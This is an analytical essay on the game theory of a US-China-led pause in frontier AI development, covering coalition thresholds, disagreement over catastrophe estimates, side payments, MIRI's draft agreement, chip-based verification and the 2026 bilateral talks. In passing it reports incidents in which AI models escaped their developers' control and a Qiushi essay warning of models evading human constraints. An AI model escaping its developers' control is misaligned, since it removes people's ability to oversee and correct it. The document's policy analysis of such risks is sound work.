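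The experiment also did not treat safety as a public good. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could free-ride on an opponent's caution. The results are therefore better evidence about what breaks an agreement than about how many members an agreement needs. If governments react as these participants did, one suspected violation could start a race that neither side had planned.

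### More than two rivals

Nearly all of these results come from two-player games. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would make a pause harder to sustain. Their payoff function can be extended to five equal rivals if the chances of winning follow the same rule. With σ = 0.1 and a winner-takes-all prize, a pause by all five is stable against defection once C exceeds about 3.1, compared with 1.6 for two. The extended function also gives the size of the minimum profitable coalition.

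| Cost of losing control (C) | k with five equal rivals |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 2.3 | 4 |
| 2.3 to 5.4 | 3 |
| 5.4 to 14.8 | 2 |
| Above 14.8 | 1 |

C measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so a larger prize lowers C and moves the rivals up the table. If C is 6, two of the five rivals can profit by pausing even if the other three don't. If the value of winning triples while the harm from a catastrophe stays the same, C falls to 2 and four of them have to pause. With only two rivals, k would stay at 2 after the same change. The two-player models therefore understate how much the prize matters when several states or companies are close to the frontier.

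*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a market of many firms, each of which divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. Mergers can help in some circumstances, and they would also leave fewer parties to bring into an agreement.

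Shared damage also cancels out in larger groups. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the damage appears in every player's payoff, so it drops out of the comparison between any two players. Adding rivals therefore doesn't make any player more careful.

One of the more hopeful results also extends to any number of firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that all the firms will stop by a certain point if each can immediately see the others stop. When one stops, the others see it and know that the next halt will be seen too, and so on until the last firm has no reason to continue alone. The argument also requires every halt to be permanent. The results on slow detection and mistrust and the cutoffs for pacing cover only two firms.

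*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race experiment to more than two companies, but with language models as the players instead of people. No one has tested how groups of three or more people would behave in such a race.

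## What if the members disagree about the danger?

So far, everyone in the two-power example has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Real governments are unlikely to agree on a figure, and each will decide based on its own estimate. A coalition is therefore profitable only if every member expects to gain, whatever the true risk is.

If the United States' estimate stays at 10% while China's varies, the United States gains 3.9 from the pair in every case, because once China has joined, its estimate doesn't affect how much dangerous development stops.

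| China's estimate | Coverage China needs | China's gain in the pair | Partners China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 3.9 | The United States |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.5 | The United States |
| 3% | 0.95 | −0.86 | The United States and most of the rest |
| 2% | More than 1 | −1.54 | No coalition is enough |

China breaks even in the pair if it puts the danger at about 4.3%. At 3%, restraint by the whole world would be worth only 2.4 to China, so it needs coverage of 0.95, but the pair provides only 0.85. If five countries hold equal shares of the remaining 0.15, four of them must join before China gains, so the smallest profitable coalition that includes China grows from two members to six. At 2%, restraint by the whole world would be worth 1.6, less than the fixed cost of 2, so China would lose even if every country held back.

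The same pattern appears in Kolstad's model, where three members were enough when cutting a unit of pollution returned 0.4 of the cost to each country. If countries believed the return was only 0.15, they would need seven members.

If China puts the danger at 10% and the United States is the doubter, the cutoffs for the pair are the same, because both powers bear the same costs. The consequences are worse, though, because China and the rest of the world cover only 0.45 between them and would lose 1.7 each by holding back without the United States. The United States, by contrast, can still gain 1.8 by holding back with the rest of the world when China is the doubter. So if the United States puts the danger at 3%, nearly everyone has to join for a coalition to be profitable, and at 2% no coalition is profitable.

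### Why the lowest estimate counts most

A coalition can ignore the doubts of a country it doesn't need. If a country with a 0.03 share of dangerous development thinks the risk is zero, the United States and China can still profit. But when a single capable outsider could undo everyone else's restraint, the coalition needs every capable actor. For example, nine of ten capable developers might put the risk at 30% and hold back, while the tenth puts it at 1% and builds a dangerous system. Their average estimate of 27% doesn't affect the outcome.

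Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out how quickly the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of actors. In their model, N people acting for the common good can each take a step that affects everybody. Its true value is V, and each person's estimate of V contains an independent random error. Anyone who thinks the value is positive goes ahead. If V is negative and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

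1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody makes it is 29% with two people, 50% with four, and 97% with twenty. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, because the most optimistic person decides.

One of their historical examples resembles the AI race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed.

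The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a plan that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it, so the signatory most pessimistic about the treaty decides the outcome. With AI, both problems tend to come from the same government, because the one least worried about the danger is the most likely to build a dangerous system and to refuse a treaty that would stop others from building one. Governments also want to win the race, which the model leaves out. Roussel and colleagues' threshold for pausing likewise depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be.

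The model overestimates the problem if the actors' errors are correlated. Laboratories that read the same research and run similar tests will often make the same mistake, so each additional laboratory adds less danger than the formula implies. Shared errors are also dangerous, because everyone may be too optimistic at once.

A rational actor can also correct for the curse. In auctions, sensible bidders bid below their own estimates because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. Similarly, an actor considering a risky step can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when typical errors are as large as the usual variation in value, each of two people should act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational unilateralists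 aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the curse doesn't afflict all agents. That is right in principle, but it would require a government to treat its own confidence as a sign that it had probably made an error, and few governments reason that way about a rival's warnings.

Another critic, in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history doesn't show unilateral action to be especially harmful, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a good reason not to apply their principle to every disputed invention. It is less reassuring about AI, because a permanent loss of control couldn't be undone, unlike most past mistakes, which people could learn from and correct.

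### Paying a doubtful member

At 3%, China loses 0.86 in the pair while the United States gains 3.9. Any payment from the United States to China between those two figures leaves both better off by their own estimates. If the United States pays 2, for example, its net gain is 1.9 and China's is 1.14.

Payments can make joining worthwhile for both powers even when their estimates of the danger are far apart. If China saw no danger at all, it would lose 2.9 by joining, and the United States could cover that loss and still gain 1.0. Each power's estimate has to be at least 4.3% without payments, but if the powers have the same costs and would lose equally from a catastrophe, payments make it enough for the average of their estimates to reach that level. For example, if the American estimate fell to 6%, China's would have to be at least 2.5%.

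These calculations assume that nobody holds back if the talks fail. If the rest of the world would step in instead, the United States could get 1.8 without China, so it would pay China at most 2.1. China would get about 1.7 from the other two's restraint without joining, so it would want more than 2.5 to join. The two powers could then no longer agree on a price. All three could still reach a deal if they first settled who pays, because the United States and the rest of the world would each gain 4.2 if China joined them, and China would ask for only about 1.3.

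Trade concessions or debt relief would work as payment, but advanced chips might add to the danger if the agreement later broke down. Paying in instalments would give the United States some protection against a partner that accepted payment and then resumed building.

### The temptation to seem unconcerned

Paying countries that doubt the danger gives worried countries a reason to feign doubt. Suppose China puts the risk at 10% and would gain 3.9 from the pair without any payment. If it can persuade Washington that its estimate is 3%, it can ask for almost 3.9 more.

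Washington can use the same tactic. If both powers claim to put the danger at 3%, each appears to need a payment of 0.86 that the other appears unable to make. They could then fail to form a coalition worth 7.8 to them together. A government may also mislead itself this way if officials who know the negotiating position stop reporting evidence against it.

The leader in a race is tempted to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened rival may stop trying to catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that China had described the American companies' proposed slowdown as a "Cold War tactic". The companies may be sincere, but Beijing can't easily tell a sincere warning from one meant to preserve an American lead.

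A very worried government may build AI as fast as one that isn't worried at all, so its actions don't reliably show how dangerous it thinks AI is. In the example, the United States would not hold back alone if it put the risk at 10%, and China would hold back alone only if it put the risk above about 26%. Companies may also race despite being worried. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

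### Sharing the evidence

A member could try to convince a doubtful partner instead of paying it. If the United States, which puts the danger at 10%, and China, which puts it at 3%, pooled what they knew and both settled on 6.5%, each would gain about 1.5 from the pair and neither would have to pay the other. Their combined gain would be the same as before, but they would no longer need to bargain over how to divide it.

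China's evidence might instead persuade the United States that the risk is only 3%. Both would then expect to lose 0.86, and the coalition would collapse, though a payment could have held it together before. If the lower figure is correct, this is the right result, because the United States had been about to pay more for protection than it was worth. If it is wrong, the two powers will have given up a precaution they needed.

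Bostrom and colleagues explain why discussion may not produce agreement. Sharing information takes time, and some of it is dangerous to share. For instance, a test that shows how a model could help build a weapon is good evidence of danger, but it is also partly a set of instructions. People also often keep disagreeing even after seeing the same facts. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they began with the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. But Washington and Beijing began with different assumptions, and each has reason to suspect the other of misreporting its conclusions.

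Evidence is easier to share when the members don't have to trust each other to accept it, as with an accident that everyone can see. It would also help to agree on how to run a test before anyone knows the result, since neither side could then choose the method that suited it.

### What researchers and lab leaders believe

AI researchers' estimates fall on both sides of the 4.3% cutoff. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the two-power example, a government that adopted the median would gain 0.5 from the pair, and one that adopted 4% would lose 0.2. Scientific American's *AI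 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey as possibly biased towards alarm.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

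Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10%, with much less spread than among the researchers. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American models. These answers aren't independent evidence, since the models were probably trained on published surveys, and they don't show what either government thinks. Kauk worries that the models' answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

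More recent surveys found greater worry, but they asked different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards, that number fell to five. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a government would give up far less to avoid that financial loss than to avoid extinction. In the formula, a 10% chance of losing 30 counts the same as a 3% chance of losing 100.

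The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who are closer to the people who would advise on a coalition. In the survey, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050, but 61% thought the probability of catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth put the risk below 5% and still thought it was high enough to stop pushing, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that someone opposes restraint. The survey closed before the summer's incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control, and its lead author expects those incidents would have changed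 the results.

People at the frontier labs have given higher figures. Many spoke up in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects the estimates of Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives Neel Nanda's estimate, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives the others in the table.

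| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
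| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", which has no agreed definition |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10% to 20% | "Doom" |

Of these, Williams's figure is closest to what the formula requires, which is the chance of catastrophe if nobody holds back. Someone who says 10% because they expect governments to step in may think the risk without restraint is much higher. The table also leaves out sceptics. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and that any figure for it is a wild guess. Hinton has similarly said that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

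### What governments have said

Neither Washington nor Beijing has put a number on the danger, and President Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 were mixed. In mid-September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

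These remarks don't show that Trump's estimate of the risk rose and then fell. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is about the size of the prize, and a president could say it whether he put the risk at 1% or 15%. Trump was also speaking to voters and to Beijing. Hendrix found that between 55% and 77% of American adults told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, which may explain a change of tone just as well as a new view of the danger could.

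The evidence from China is just as indirect. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Given the journal's standing, the leadership probably doesn't object to such warnings, but that doesn't show that it believes them or would give up anything because of them.

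The two governments seem closest on misuse. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four concerns that recur across political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It describes the last as the most debated. That is a problem for a coalition because fear of losing control is the main reason for the two powers to restrain themselves. They can keep AI away from terrorists, as they have begun to discuss, while continuing to race each other.

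Private views may differ from public statements. The Institute for Security and Technology's anonymous survey found strong agreement that mandatory regulation was necessary, but the institute found few public calls for it from the same community. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If that is typical, public statements understate the concern. But negotiators couldn't rely on this, since neither side can see how worried the other really is.

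### One power convinced, the other unsure

In *The Coalition* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, describes one such disagreement that it considers plausible. In this scenario, either the United States or China is fairly confident that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and the other is uncertain enough to hesitate. Some companies and smaller states support a halt, and others are hostile to it.

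Suppose the United States puts the risk at 90%, while China stays at 3%. The United States would gain 34.9 by holding back alone and 58.3 if China joined, so it would pay up to 23.4 for China's help. China would want about 2.2, to cover its loss in the pair and the benefit it could get from US restraint without joining. That leaves plenty of room for a deal, but China could hold out for much more than 2.2 because it knows that the United States will restrain itself in any case.

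Those figures assume that each bit of restraint helps. If a single project is enough to kill everyone, holding back alone achieves nothing, and the convinced power must also stop its rival. MIRI accepts this and argues that the prize attracts some actors too strongly for deterrence to work, so the countries that want to survive must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. It expects this to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of America's annual output. A power that believed in the danger might well pay that much. But an unconvinced rival could see the same measures as an attempt to disarm it, and might respond by racing harder.

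MIRI answers that enemies have often joined forces against a greater threat. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler. In those cases, however, an invading army had already convinced both partners of the danger. MIRI acknowledges the objection that superintelligence is not such a clear or external threat, and expects it to become clearer with time. That may happen, but the scenario is difficult because one of the two powers has to decide before the threat becomes clearer.

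The members may not need to agree about the danger. A government that doubts AI will escape control could still fear a rival that controls AI perfectly, especially if it expects to lose the race. It might then accept a mutual halt, but it would be a less dependable member because it would have a reason to leave as soon as it thought it could win.

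## Are the United States and China enough?

In the two-power example, the United States and China both gain by holding back together. But the example uses invented shares of AI development and assumes the rest of the world never catches up. By MIRI's estimates, the two countries could sustain a halt of roughly two years by themselves. A longer halt would need nearly every other country to comply.

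### How large a share do they need?

Nobody can measure coverage directly, because it depends on which AI development turns out to be dangerous. Researchers can count each country's chips, training runs or leading models, but these counts only roughly approximate coverage. It is easier to ask how wrong the example's shares could be before the answer changed.

With the costs used so far and a 10% chance of catastrophe, each member's net gain is 14q − 8. Each member gains 3.9 if outsiders control 15% of dangerous development and 1.8 if they control 30%, and the pair breaks even at 43%. So the pair can be profitable even if the example greatly understates outsiders' share.

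The split between the two powers matters more. Suppose the United States controls 0.75 of dangerous development, China 0.15 and everyone else 0.10. Together they gain 4.6 each, which is more than before. But the United States would now gain 2.5 by holding back alone, so it could no longer credibly threaten to resume dangerous development if China left. China would gain 6.0 outside the coalition, so it would leave unless the United States paid it at least 1.4 to stay. A chip count that put the United States far ahead would therefore suggest that the coalition is more profitable but less stable.

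Counting chips by country could also mislead, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, though AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict such access.

China seems to be further behind in chips than in AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same month that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, but MIRI estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the American frontier in AI models. They could both be right, because a company can train a good model on foreign chips it buys or rents, use more chips to make up for weaker ones, and copy published methods. China's share of the world's chips would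 then understate how much its restraint would matter.

### How long before others catch up?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates draw on model comparisons by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

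These lags give a rough measure of coverage. Suppose only systems beyond today's frontier are dangerous, and outsiders start building them as soon as they reach that frontier. A halt is then fully effective until the first outsider catches up and useless afterwards. A four-year halt by the two powers would be effective for two years, which gives coverage of 0.5.

| Length of halt | Coverage, US alone | Coverage, US and China | Each power's gain if both halt |
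|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | −2.4 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.20 | −5.2 |

On these assumptions, k is 1 for a halt of up to about ten months and 2 for a halt of up to three and a half years. For a longer halt, the two powers need other members. These thresholds are approximate, partly because the table uses the same costs and benefits for every length of halt. A ten-year halt would cost far more than a one-year halt and might also prevent more harm.

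Outsiders could well take longer than the table allows. In Gan's model, having nothing new to copy doubled the time a follower needed to close the gap. If it also doubled the next developer's time from two years to four, the United States and China could profit from a halt of up to seven years. An outsider that reached today's frontier would still have to develop superintelligence, and MIRI says it is unclear how long that would take.

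The two powers also would not have to accept the losses in the last rows of the table, because they could resume development when an outsider came close to catching up. The halt would then last only as long as their lead.

### The falling cost of catching up

A third country's main obstacle is the cost of computing power, which depends on how large a dangerous training run has to be. According to MIRI, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its top speed in its fastest number format, the hardware for a 100-day run would cost the following.

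| Size of training run (operations) | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 116 | $3.6 million |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | $360 million |
| 10^27 | 116,000 | $3.6 billion |

Any government could afford the first of these, as could many companies and universities, but only rich states and large companies could afford the last. The figures leave out buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments, which would raise the total cost considerably. A buyer also has to find someone willing to sell the chips.

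But the cost falls as training methods improve. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 3 each year, an outsider could match the 10^27 run with 13,000 chips after two years. After five years it would need fewer than 500, costing $15 million, so a medium-sized company could afford a project that had initially required a rich state. At Barnett's fastest rate, a factor of 60 each year, an outsider would need 1,900 chips after one year and 32 after two. That rate is unlikely to continue for long, particularly if the leading labs had stopped contributing to it.

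Released models make the outsider's task easier still, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further without paying for the original training. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, from China, and gpt-oss-120B, from the United States, were trained with about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively. If the two powers agreed to stop tomorrow, they could keep future models from being released, but every outsider would still start from the best model already available for download.

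### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI believes that a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Its draft agreement, published in November 2025, shows what the United States and China might have to do to keep everyone else from catching up for that long.

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its governing Executive Council. Other states with significant power, or with specific leverage over AI development, might join the council later. MIRI wants to keep the council small so that members can change the rules quickly.

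The coalition would restrict training according to the number of operations a run uses.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

People could keep using existing AI systems, but nobody could hold more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify, since better methods could otherwise undo the limits on training.

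These limits are much stricter than any that governments are discussing. A July 2026 article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) compared how countries define the most advanced systems. South Korea's AI law uses a reference point of about 10^26 operations, a Chinese framework has a special tier near that level, and a draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar threshold. MIRI would ban building any model above one hundredth of that level, whereas the governments' thresholds mostly determine which models get closer scrutiny.

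MIRI sets the limit so low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous system. Setting it too high could be disastrous, and better methods will make a run of any given size more powerful by the time an agreement takes effect. The limit on chips is low for the same reasons. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s could complete a 10^22 run in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored group could break the ban only very slowly. But if methods improved threefold each year, a 10^24 run begun after two years would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 does today, which is about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

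A cautious limit means many more states must comply. If only runs of 10^27 operations were dangerous, the coalition would need to watch the few states and companies able to buy 100,000 chips. If runs just above 10^24 might be dangerous, it has to watch anyone with about a hundred chips. MIRI accepts this and says a halt must extend to all countries. So nearly every state must comply, though two may still be enough to start the process.

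MIRI acknowledges that the draft has costs. The world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose sensitive information. The plan would also create some new openings for authoritarian power, though MIRI thinks the present course creates more. More than a year ago, MIRI considered the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will didn't exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

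### Can two powers bring in the rest?

MIRI thinks the United States and China can be enough. Most frontier development takes place in these two countries, and both have enormous influence over others. They could offer coalition members protection and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. MIRI expects that a coalition led by the two, if it were "very ASI-concerned" (concerned about artificial superintelligence), could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

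If so, the United States and China are what Heal and Kunreuther call a minimum critical coalition, a group whose decision leads everyone else to follow. This is a stronger property than being profitable, and it would let the two countries attempt a much longer halt than they could profitably sustain alone.

The two-power example gives some idea of what it would take to bring in the rest of the world, which gets 6.8 if it stays outside and 6.0 if it joins. It would therefore need 0.8 in compensation to join. Its membership would raise each power's gain from 3.9 to 6.0, so the two powers could easily pay the 0.8 out of their combined extra gain of 4.2.

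The rest of the world consists of many actors, though. If it is five countries with 0.03 each, and each faces the full fixed cost of 2, any one of them would get 7.76 by staying out while the others joined. Each would then want 1.76 to join, or 8.8 in total, but the two powers would gain only 4.2. They could pay all five only if the fixed cost for each small country fell to about 1.1. A cost that low is plausible for countries with little to inspect. Otherwise the powers would have to rely on threats, or on their control of something the others need, such as chips.

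The United States and China have much more reason to pay other countries to join if restraint achieves nothing until coverage reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the two lose 2.9 each if they act without the others and gain 6.0 each if everyone joins, so together they would be willing to spend up to 17.8 to bring the others in. The threshold also gives any country large enough to keep coverage below it more power to demand a high price for joining.

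MIRI's condition that the coalition be very worried about superintelligence also matters. Pressing other countries means accepting diplomatic quarrels, lost trade and perhaps the risk of conflict in order to close gaps that look small at the time. A power that put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would gain only 0.5 from the pair, too little to justify much of this. And if Washington and Beijing fell out over Taiwan or trade, each would want to protect its allies from the other's sanctions.

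### Could they check on each other?

The two powers would also have to convince each other that they weren't cheating. MIRI assumes they distrust each other and puts most of its effort into verification, which depends on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

First, the coalition would find the chips that already exist. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers. Next, it would track new chips from the few companies that make them. Finally, it would check what the chips in monitored facilities were doing, especially whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might partly replace inspections.

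The United States and China would each be able to gather evidence independently, so neither would have to trust the other's reports or an international body's. This is a sensible answer to distrust, but it doesn't remove the worry about espionage, because the access that lets inspectors confirm a halt could also show them how a rival's data centres work. Even talks raise this problem, since Chinese officials can read that former US officials have argued for them partly as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

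How good verification has to be depends on how safety changes with coverage. If safety rises in proportion to coverage, rough checks would be enough, because China would have to hide about 93% of its AI development before the United States lost by taking part. If China secretly continued a sixth of its development, for example, coverage would fall from 0.85 to 0.80, and the United States' gain would fall from 3.9 to 3.2.

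With a threshold, the United States and China would not be enough. In the earlier case, the world has 2 million advanced chips and a dangerous run needs 100,000. If China holds 30% of the chips, or 600,000, it could cheat by hiding one in six. After a year in which methods improved threefold, it would need to hide only one in eighteen. The inspectors' job therefore gets harder every year unless the coalition also stops the research, which is much more difficult to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

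MIRI's 16-chip limit would make this kind of cheating harder. A government would need 6,250 sites to assemble 100,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any one site, and training a single model across them would be slow. If it used a few large sites instead, their heavy power use would make them hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. The limit is much less useful against a developer who needs only a few dozen chips, which the fastest estimates of progress suggest could be enough within two years.

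Even if both governments wanted a halt, weak verification would limit how long it could last. For the first year or two, it would depend on detecting large data centres, which both countries do well. Over ten years, each would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly finding ways to develop AI without them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They held their first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry.

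Later that month, Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

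The incident channel has gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The GCSP article offers a definition of an incident they could use, covering thefts of model parameters, harmful cyberattacks carried out by AI, and significant losses of control, with a report due within about 72 hours.

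The White House made clear that it did not want the talks to lead to international rules. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Trump had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The same article reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

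Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

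This agreement is so far known mainly from Bessent's account. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any result from the round of dialogue due by November.

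### How far this is from restraint

None of these steps requires either country to slow AI development, so the coverage of everything agreed in 2026 is zero if only such restraint counts. A government can warn its rival about an accident, compare testing methods and keep a human in charge of its missiles while training the most powerful model it can.

The agreements may still be worth having. An incident channel takes little effort or money, doesn't help a rival catch up, and helps both sides avoid mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. Each government also has its own reasons to keep its generals in command of its weapons, so it might follow the agreed military rule even if the other did not. Barrett's theory predicts agreements like these, which were easier to reach because they require little that the parties wouldn't do anyway.

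Some of the contacts could make real restraint easier later. If American and Chinese experts tested models the same way, their governments might reach similar estimates of the danger. A channel that both sides used honestly would give them practice in sharing bad news. But it would do little to shorten the detection lag that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a government secretly racing ahead would have no accident to report.

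The two governments are still competing over the inputs to AI. The Commerce Department's new limits on China's access to advanced chips came three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained afterwards (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this puts a high value on the race loss. A halt covering both countries would also protect it from Chinese models, but only if it trusted the verification.

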